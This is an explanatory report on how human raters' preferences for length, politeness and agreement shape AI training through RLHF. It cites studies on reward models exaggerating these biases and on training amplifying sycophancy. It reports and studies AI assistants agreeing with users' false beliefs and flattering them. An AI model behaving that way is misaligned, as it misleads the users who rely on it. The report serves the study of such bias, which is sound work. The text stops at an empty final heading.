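# Who decides which influences on human judgments an AI should ignore

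## How human judgments train an AI, and what it means to ignore part of them

Companies that build AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, train them partly on people's judgments of their answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The developers turn many such judgments into a signal that steers the assistant toward answers people would probably choose. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the people who judge the answers are raters, also called annotators or labelers.

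Raters respond to an answer's accuracy, which nobody minds, but also to its length, its politeness and whether it agrees with them. Developers often call these other influences biases, or "spurious", and try to remove them from the training. Yet they did affect the people whose opinions the developers had asked for. In this report, overriding the ratings means training or ranking an AI against them because someone has decided that an influence behind them should not count.

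### From a comparison to a training signal

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first take a language model that can only continue text and train it on example conversations until it answers questions. They then collect comparisons from raters and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. In the last step, the assistant produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The raters take no part in this last step, so the assistant is adjusted according to predictions of their choices.

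Each comparison records little about the rater's judgment. Lambert's chapter on preference data describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, used in Anthropic's early work, that has no tie, so the rater must favor one answer. Developers usually reduce either rating to a single bit, chosen or rejected. The chosen answer may be incorrect, since it only had to beat the other one. The bit also doesn't record the rater's reason, so choosing an answer for its accuracy produces the same data as choosing it for its friendly tone.

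To turn these bits into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater chooses A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

This is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gave A a lead of 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B.

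Suppose that 73 out of 100 raters choose the longer of two equally accurate answers. The best fit then scores the longer answer about 1 point higher. Suppose also that 62 out of 100 raters choose the accurate answer when two answers are equally long, which makes accuracy worth about 0.5 points. If the two effects simply add up, a long inaccurate answer scores about half a point higher than a short accurate one, and training will push the assistant toward it. If a developer removes the point for length, the short accurate answer scores higher instead. The developer can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether to remove length or accuracy, because both entered the scores through raters' choices.

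The mixture is much harder to separate with real answers. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists what a reward model compresses into one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture, the interface, and any nudge from how the comparison was framed.

### Human ratings beside AI judges and written criteria

In 2026, human comparisons are one of several sources of training signal. When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or a piece of code, developers can train on the result of the check. For other tasks, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of evaluation methods, the two dominant forms of supervision are pairwise preferences and rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. An AI model can replace the human judge in both.

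Cost is a large part of the reason. Lambert estimates that a single piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, his book describes human data as noisy but low in bias, and AI judgments as consistent but high in bias, so an AI judge's quirks appear systematically in the assistant trained on its judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same main title as Lambert's book, describes the substitution formally. The probability that an AI judge prefers one answer replaces the probability that a human does, and any bias in the judge can distort the training objective.

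How much each source contributes to the leading assistants is not public. Lambert calls the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown, and the book's chapter on synthetic data reports that the leading companies still treat human preference data as an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. It also describes training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a written statement of how the assistant should behave.

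NVIDIA disclosed more in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). Its researchers combined a preference dataset named HelpSteer3, comparisons by users of the public website Arena, and synthetic safety examples. A language model trained as a judge compared every pair of answers to a prompt. The researchers then adjusted the scores for length and added a bonus for conciseness, subject to a condition on quality. They report that the model generates less text without getting worse. That is a good engineering reason for the adjustment, but it doesn't establish whether the people who liked longer answers were mistaken.

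Moving from raters to an AI judge or a rubric does not remove the need for someone to say what counts. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model picks whichever answer fits a given principle better. A rubric spells the matter out further. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum,

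$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $c_k$ a criterion, $s$ the score on that criterion and $w_k$ its weight. Somebody, or some model, has to choose both the criteria and the weights. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request from a museum curator who wants five mysterious artifacts for an exhibition. One item is a hard rule that the answer contain exactly five. Another, of lower priority, rewards the avoidance of unnecessary detail, and a third asks for engaging language. So the rubric contains a ruling on length and a ruling on tone before anybody has compared two answers. Often a language model writes the rubric, but then it follows a prompt, and the prompt Lambert prints for science questions already names style, clarity and completeness among the things to consider.

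Human raters work from detailed instructions agreed between the developer and the firm that supplies the data. Lambert gives the example of InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, whose raters received pages of instructions from OpenAI on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. Some of what looks like the public's taste in the finished ratings may therefore reflect the developer's instructions. But raters sometimes disregard the instructions and follow their own values.

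### Length, politeness and agreement

Three influences serve as recurring examples, and length is the easiest to see. In an example from Lambert's lecture, a rater prefers a longer answer to the one-word answer "Paris". The longer version adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. These extra facts may be welcome or may be padding, but the rater's preference looks the same either way.

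Politeness, which here includes warmth, concerns how something is said. Lambert imagines a user panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practice, sleep and stop overthinking it. A warmer one first acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single run-through and says it is fine to rest. The practical advice is nearly the same, but the difference in tone is hard to dismiss as irrelevant when the user has just asked for help with panic.

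Agreement means that an answer sides with the user's stated view or flatters the user. People call it sycophancy when they judge it excessive. Unlike length, agreement can't be determined from the answer alone, because the same paragraph on rent control agrees with one reader and contradicts another. For this reason, Lambert asks in a chapter on preference data whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, a question inspired by the researcher John Schulman.

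In that chapter, Lambert classes sycophancy, verbosity and formatting habits as biases, and regards mitigating such biases as the difference between good and great preference data. In the introduction to the same book, he credits RLHF with producing the warm and engaging answers that users now expect, and illustrates the change with a long, heavily formatted guide to better sleep. These views don't contradict each other outright, since a person can welcome some formatting and object to too much. But Lambert drew the line between the welcome influence and the bias himself, as any developer must, because the ratings did not show where it lay.

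### What "spurious" means

In statistics, "spurious" has a fairly settled meaning. Two things are spuriously correlated when they vary together although neither causes the other, either by chance or because a third thing drives both. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The tidal range and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon, but altering the tide would not brighten the night. The usual test for a cause is an intervention, which means changing one thing to see whether the other changes too.

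By that test, these influences are not spurious. Suppose a researcher lengthens an answer, keeps everything else as constant as possible, and finds that raters choose it more often. Then length affected their choice. The same goes for adding a polite phrase or a sentence of agreement. Someone who calls such an influence spurious must therefore mean that it should not have affected the raters, or that the AI should not be trained on its effect.

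A developer could reasonably reply that the ratings were supposed to measure quality, and that length is spuriously correlated with quality because long answers tend to contain more work but are not better for being long. This use of "spurious" is coherent, but it requires somebody to define quality independently of what raters choose, and that definition includes a judgment about what ought to count.

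Machine-learning researchers broadened the meaning of "spurious" long before anyone applied the word to raters. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) begin with the statistical definition but use the term for "non-essential" features of an input, such as the background of a photograph, whose link to the correct label tends to change when the data change. For example, a model that has learned to recognize cows by the pasture behind them will fail to recognize a cow in the desert.

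To find out what researchers mean by "spurious" in practice, Bell and Wang searched an academic database for papers that mention spurious correlations, spurious features or shortcuts, and found 713. From a random 200 they kept 49 relevant papers and added 16 that those papers often cited. Each of them coded the 65 papers independently, and they then agreed on a set of categories. They applied these categories to the remaining papers, for a final sample of 287. Only 12 of these, or 4%, used a causal definition. The rest used what Bell and Wang call pragmatic frames, which are justifications based on what a correlation does in use. A paper could use more than one frame.

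The most common frame, used in 126 papers, was generalizability: a correlation is spurious if it fails on new data. Bell and Wang quote a paper on image classifiers that objects to cues which fit most training examples but "do not hold in general". Another 104 papers used relevance, with one objecting to patterns "not inherently relevant to the learning problem". Harmfulness appeared in 80 papers, one of which warns of "unfair biases and poor performance on minority groups". The last frame, human-likeness, appeared in 53 papers and rejects cues that a person would not use, as when an image classifier identifies an animal by its texture but people go by its shape.

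These frames lead to different conclusions about a rater's preference for longer answers. Human-likeness favors keeping length as a criterion, since a human has just used it. Generalizability depends on whether the assistant's eventual users share the paid raters' taste. Relevance depends on what the answer was for, and harmfulness on how much time the extra reading takes or what a flattering falsehood leads someone to do. In the image examples, the developer can show that the classifier got a cow wrong, because the animal is a cow whatever the labeler likes, but when the label is itself a preference, there is no such independent fact to check it against.

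Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer or user intends. They studied published papers, so their evidence shows how researchers justify calling a correlation spurious, but it cannot show that every use of the label is arbitrary. For instance, once a researcher names the new data that matter, an experiment can settle whether a correlation holds there, though no experiment can settle which data matter.

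### Kinds of preference

Arguments over whether to override a rating are usually about which kind of preference the training should serve. A revealed preference is what observers infer a person wants from the person's choices. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. An informed preference, also called an idealized preference, is what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned soundly.

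What a rater chooses, what they say they prefer, and what they would prefer if better informed may not agree. A rater might pick the longer of two answers but say in a survey that short answers are better, and might have picked the shorter one if they had known that the longer one repeats itself. RLHF records the choice. Economists have long disputed how much a choice establishes on its own, and Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice and preference are not the same thing. Still, a developer who sets the recorded choice aside in favor of what the rater reports, or would want if better informed, is replacing one judgment with another. What justifies ruling out an influence that did affect the raters, and who may decide to do so?

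## Measuring how far length, politeness and agreement move raters

Before anyone can decide whether an AI should ignore an influence, they need to know whether it exists, how strong it is and where it enters the training. It can enter at three steps. First, the raters themselves may prefer longer answers. In the earlier example, 73 out of 100 chose the longer answer, which supports a reward lead of about 1 point. Second, the reward model may exaggerate that preference. If it gives the longer answer a lead of 2 points, it predicts that 88 out of 100 raters would choose it. Third, training on these scores may make the assistant write long answers nearly every time. Someone who sees only the finished assistant can't tell how much of its wordiness came from each step.

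### Correlating features with ratings

The easiest way to measure the effect of length is to take existing ratings and count how often the longer answer in each pair won. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) did this for three datasets in *A Long Way To Go*. The longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people compared answers to general questions, 59.6% in a set of technical questions where upvotes decided the winner, and 63.1% in a set whose preferences came from a program. The WebGPT figure is the smallest and the only one that comes from people comparing two answers side by side.

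A program can count words but not confidence or friendliness, so researchers often have a language model label such traits. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) had a model mark which answer in each pair showed more of a trait and compared the marks with people's votes. Its score for a trait amounts to the share of pairs in which people chose the answer with more of the trait, minus the share in which they chose the other. In votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), verbosity scored 0.16, slightly behind structured formatting at 0.17 and ahead of factual correctness at 0.11. In the MultiPref dataset, verbosity scored 0.30 to 0.32 with expert raters and 0.37 with non-experts.

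These scores treat each trait on its own. Regression estimates the effects of many traits together. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful answer for Anthropic. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted the formula

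$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The value $\phi_i$ is $+1$ if answer A has more of feature $i$, $-1$ if B does, and 0 if they are equal, while $\alpha_i$ is the weight that best explains the raters' choices. With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone sometimes came out ahead. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

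Regression can only hold constant what somebody has labeled. A longer answer often says more, and if the labels miss the extra content, the estimated effect of length will include the effect of that content. Even when the labels are good, the effects of features that tend to occur together are hard to separate. Sharma and colleagues had to combine agreement with the user's stated views and agreement with the user's implied views into one effect, because the separate estimates were unreliable.

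### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct test uses a counterfactual pair, two versions of the same answer that ideally differ in a single feature. To make one, a researcher can ask a language model to lengthen an answer and change nothing else. But the model may also smooth the grammar or alter the tone. The researcher therefore has the model shorten the long version, then compares the two rewrites. Since the same model wrote both, its unintended changes should largely cancel out.

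Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used such pairs to compare people with AI models on five features: length, structure (list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For the first three, they took 100 questions from Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, including one that suggests modern art is lazy. The 100 vagueness questions were about research on language processing, and people wrote 78 of them.

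For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority judgment counted. Paid participants in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the features, while the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise. The researchers also ran four reward models on all of these pairs and used three general-purpose models as judges.

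On average, people slightly disfavored the five features, while a strong reward model clearly favored them. Having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with the human labels and +0.36 with the reward model's labels. People chose the lengthened answer in 33.7% of pairs, and the reward models chose it in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

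Lists and sycophancy are exceptions that the averages obscure. The reward models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much. For sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable answer about half the time and the reward models slightly less often. Only the general-purpose models favored agreement more than people did, choosing it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

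The two methods gave different results for jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time, yet people mostly rejected jargon in the counterfactual pairs. The researchers suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable. Another possibility is that jargon in ordinary answers comes with real expertise, which the raters were rewarding.

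Counterfactual pairs also isolate a feature only if the rewriting changes nothing else. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long one also mentions jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and a stress hormone, and its prose is stiff. A person may prefer the short version because they dislike the long one's style, or the long version because they want the extra facts. The test measures the effect of this kind of lengthening, and a longer answer with a well-chosen example might do much better.

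### Older and newer measurements of agreement

Sharma and colleagues also tested agreement directly. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. For each, they prepared a convincing answer that agreed with the user, a short correction, and a correction with an explanation. The preference model, or reward model, used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

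The 95% figure does not isolate the effect of agreement, because the answers also differed in detail and persuasiveness. The short corrections gave no details, and the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score. Crowd workers compared the agreeing answers only with the explained corrections. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, and they could not look anything up. Their mistakes are therefore better evidence that a good argument can fool people than that people like being agreed with.

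*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) tested on a larger scale whether human raters prefer agreement even when it is inappropriate. An AI grader judged the validity of each user's claims and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched the researchers' own labels on about 92% of the examples they checked. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the winning answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

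| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it comes from cases in which the user was right. But Arena's voters strongly favored agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the kind of case that worries critics of sycophancy, while Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly against it.

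Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the three groups did different tasks. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, HH-RLHF's crowd workers pretended to be the user, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. These are correlations in existing data, so other features of agreeable answers may also explain some of the gap. Still, the results suggest that there is no single human taste for agreement that developers could measure once and then remove.

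### The thinner evidence on politeness and warmth

The effect of politeness is less clear. Sharma and colleagues included politeness, friendliness and empathy among their 23 features, so the ceiling of about 6 points applies to each. In the Arena votes that Findeis and colleagues studied, politeness was not among the five most encouraged traits or the five most discouraged. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found an affirmative tone in 7.3% of the answers that Arena's voters preferred and 6.45% of those they rejected.

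In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena tried to separate emotional tone from substance by adding emoji counts and five levels of sentiment to its statistical model. It cautions that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go along with better answers.

Two experiments varied warmth on purpose, and neither found a clear benefit. In the first study of *CompanionSim* (2026), participants in the United States rated chatbots slightly less likable when the researchers had prompted the chatbots to act like companions. In a pilot for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), participants found a fitness-coaching chatbot without empathy more enjoyable and more satisfying than one with it. But the empathetic chatbot wrote longer replies, and participants complained about responses that were too long, so the pilot can't separate the effect of warmth from that of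 length.

Acting as a companion also involves much more than being polite. None of these studies gave human raters pairs of answers that differed only in politeness, so it remains uncertain how much politeness influences them.

### How the reward model exaggerates a tilt

A reward model can learn a strong preference for a format from very little data. Zhang and colleagues first trained a reward model on a dataset from which they had removed every example containing a list. It chose an answer with a list over the same answer without one 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with the list always won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the rate rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favoring bold text raised the rate for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

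Lists and long answers are easier to detect than quality, so an easy and consistent pattern can outweigh everything else in the data. Singhal and colleagues saw something similar with length. Their reward models learned little from most comparisons, and the ones they predicted with confidence overwhelmingly favored the longer answer. The pattern was strongest for WebGPT, the dataset in which human raters had the weakest preference for longer answers.

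Agreement could spread similarly. If users are usually right, raters will often reward agreement for good reasons, but a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it, because they did not train models on the three datasets.

The researchers showed that a model can learn inappropriate agreement even without human raters who favor it. They had a language model write rubrics for 20 values, chosen because they seemed likely to reward agreement. The rubric for social harmony had an AI judge reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one small model with a rubric that emphasized it and another with a rubric for its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second. The difference is modest, and the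 researchers picked the values to produce one. Still, a developer who found that a rubric had caused such agreement in an assistant could fix the rubric without contradicting any human rater.

An assistant's agreement depends on its prompt as well as its training. In another of their experiments, placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 finished models.

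### How training amplifies a small tilt

Training also makes answers longer, even when the reward model is accurate. Singhal and colleagues separated the rise in reward during training into higher scores for answers of the same length and a shift toward longer answers. On two of their three datasets, they attribute around 70% to 90% of the gain to the shift. In the most extreme run, on WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 at constant length, while the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words).

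Singhal and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only length, and reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had achieved. However, language models simulating human annotators judged that improvement, and such models often rate longer outputs higher. The researchers cautioned that people "may legitimately prefer longer and more informative outputs".

For agreement, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a small tilt grow. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and a base model that sometimes endorses the belief and sometimes corrects it. Training seeks high rewards while keeping the new model close to the base model. In the ideal case, this multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward:

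$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the training. $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the base model agrees with probability $p$, agreement changes by

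$$P_\beta(\text{agree}) - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over correcting ones. Agreement therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When training is weak, this comes down to whether agreeing answers get a higher reward on average. Strong training gives more weight to the very highest rewards, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can be enough. The factor $p(1-p)$ means that a base model that almost always corrects the user leaves training little to amplify.

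Suppose 56 out of 100 raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. A reward model that reflects this preference accurately, without exaggerating it, scores agreeing answers 0.24 points higher. If the base model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and the rewards don't otherwise differ, training with $\beta = 1$ raises agreement to 24%. Agreement reaches 46% with $\beta = 5$ and 74% with $\beta = 10$.

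Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in rewards back to the raters. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing one, then average over the pairs. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the difference in mean reward. The average can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer most of the time. For example, suppose there are ten equally common pairs, and 60% of raters favor the agreeing answer in nine of them but only 2% do in the tenth. Raters then choose the agreeing answer about 54% of the time overall, but the average is slightly negative, so weak training will reduce agreement.

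The researchers had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a simple substitute for training. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

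This confirms the direction of the effect, but also means that correction scored higher on most prompts. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found mixed effects too. Some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's training, and selecting answers by its preference model's scores reduced others. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modeling. Their proofs support this for an ideal reward model. But their experiments measured reward models, not raters, so they can't show how much of the bias toward sycophancy came from people.

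### Correcting a model or overriding a rater

If a reward model gives longer answers a lead of 2 points when raters' choices support only 1, reducing the lead to 1 corrects the model to match the raters' preference. Reducing it further, to 0, overrides that preference. The same code might make both changes, but only the second requires an argument that the raters were mistaken or that their preference should not count.

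*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports both kinds of change. Bharadwaj and colleagues say that a reward model should ideally choose an answer with a given feature about as often as people do. To reduce their reward models' exaggerated preferences, they retrained the models on new pairs in which an answer with the feature always lost. Retraining for length, jargon and vagueness together corrected the preferences for length and jargon, judged by the human standard. The rate at which the models chose longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, closer to the human 33.7%, and the rate for answers with jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human 20.9%.

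They also trained separate models against lists and sycophancy, although the original models already matched people on lists and chose sycophantic answers less often than people did. Disagreement with the human majority rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. With so few pairs, both increases could be due to chance. But the intention is clear, because the training data penalized both features regardless of what people had chosen. The researchers call the result overcorrection, but it could equally be called an override of people's choices. Someone who believes flattery is bad for people might welcome it.

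When two answers differ only in bold text or an affirmative tone, Zhang and colleagues expect an unbiased reward model to choose each about 50% of the time. This standard doesn't distinguish a model that mispredicts people's choices from one that reproduces them. If people choose the bold version 65% of the time, a model that does the same is accurate, and moving it to 50% overrides their preference. The paper also lists human evaluators among the "preference models" that show format biases, which leaves no human standard for correcting the others.

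What restoring the raters' view would mean for the amplification in training is harder to say. When 56% of raters prefer agreement, an assistant could always agree, which satisfies the majority every time, or agree 56% of the time, which matches the split. The ratings alone don't show which policy is better. Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep training from raising agreement above the base model's level. In the example above, the required penalty is 0.24 points, which exactly cancels the lead that the raters' choices had given to agreement. The justification is that the user's belief is false, a fact that did not come from the raters' choices.

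Even a simple correction needs a reliable record of what people prefer, and the record in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* is less reliable than its percentages make it seem. After excluding ties and three-way splits, Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement among the judges on length. They count a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds, so the judges were unanimous on only about one in six of the remaining pairs.

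## Checking whether the rater had a stable preference

A rater who must pick one of two answers will pick one even if they don't care which is better, so the data don't show whether they had a preference. If many raters had no preference about length or flattery, a developer who ignored those influences would not be overriding what they wanted. The usual way to check is to ask the same person again and see whether they make the same choice.

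### Answers without opinions

Political scientists faced this problem long before AI developers did. In the late 1950s, researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions at intervals of about two years. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from guessing alone. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and answered more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

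The political scientist Christopher Achen objected that people's real attitudes are mostly stable and that vague questions make their answers vary. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) proposed instead that people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever comes to mind. They drew on a telephone survey that asked 457 people three policy questions and asked 360 of them again about a month later. Interviewers also asked what the questions brought to mind. People made about four relevant comments per question, and across the two interviews about two thirds gave reasons on both sides, so answers can change because people have conflicting opinions, even when they do have views on the issue.

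Psychologists reached a similar view of choices in general. People often have no ready-made ranking of the options and form a judgment only when asked. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) credits this idea, called constructed preference, to Paul Slovic's work from 1995. One sign of a constructed preference is that people may choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate the two separately. Another is that they choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

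Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains some information about what the person wants, but it depends on how the question was asked. Most preferences between AI answers are probably constructed, since raters have no opinion about the answers before reading them. Someone who reads two replies to a panicking user and likes the warmer one has a real preference, even though they formed it on the spot.

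### Asking the same rater again

Few preference datasets include the same comparison twice, but the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does. Its participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them returned three days later to judge 75 pairs again. They favored the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

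With so few pairs, the gap between those two rates could be due to chance. Even so, the gap led the researchers to test their models only on the "much better" judgments, which were 291 of the 673 comparisons in which a participant had favored one answer. A rule like this removes mild preferences, which may well include a liking for a slightly warmer tone.

The 68% is also compatible with very different accounts of the raters. Suppose that in 36% of comparisons the rater has a settled preference and repeats it, and in the other 64% the rater guesses. Half of the guesses will match by luck, so the total is 36% plus 32%, or 68%. Now suppose instead that every rater leans toward one answer and picks it 80% of the time. The chance of making the same choice twice is

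$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

If raters are guessing, most of the comparisons recorded no preference. If they are leaning, all of them did. A third round wouldn't settle the matter, because both accounts predict the same choice all three times in 52% of comparisons. The predictions only separate in a fourth round, at 44% for guessing and 41% for leaning. (These figures ignore ties.)

Some judgments are much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, no score changed by more than one point. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality, and one point is a generous margin on that scale. Yet these raters often disagreed with each other about similarity of meaning, with an agreement of 0.33 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is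 perfect, so disagreement between raters is poor evidence that any one of them is unsteady.

### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for inconsistent raters. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find cases where one person had scored two items with similar meanings. They called the pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences.

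By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is routine rather than caused by a few careless raters.

The 35.7% rate in PluriHarms overstates how inconsistent the raters were. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair were not identical, and the researchers themselves thought that four of the pairs differed in how harmful they were. In one pair, for instance, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details the school keeps. In 106 cases, a rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought a careful person should. The 35.7% includes these cases as inconsistencies, although the researchers' detailed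 analysis counts them as consistent.

The three pairs of requests considered equivalent are better evidence. The two scores in these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. However, a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

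PRISM allows a stricter test because some people scored an identical answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where these scores differed by at least 15 points and sorted them by hand.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 by one person | Exclude or give less weight |
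| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

All 44 cases in the table were inconsistent to begin with, so it can't show what share of ordinary ratings are non-attitudes. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to score such a reply high or low. But a greeting is mostly politeness, so this reasoning nearly assumes that nobody cares about politeness.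 Identical text also doesn't guarantee an identical situation, since a reply may suit one point in a conversation better than another.

### Swapping the chosen answer

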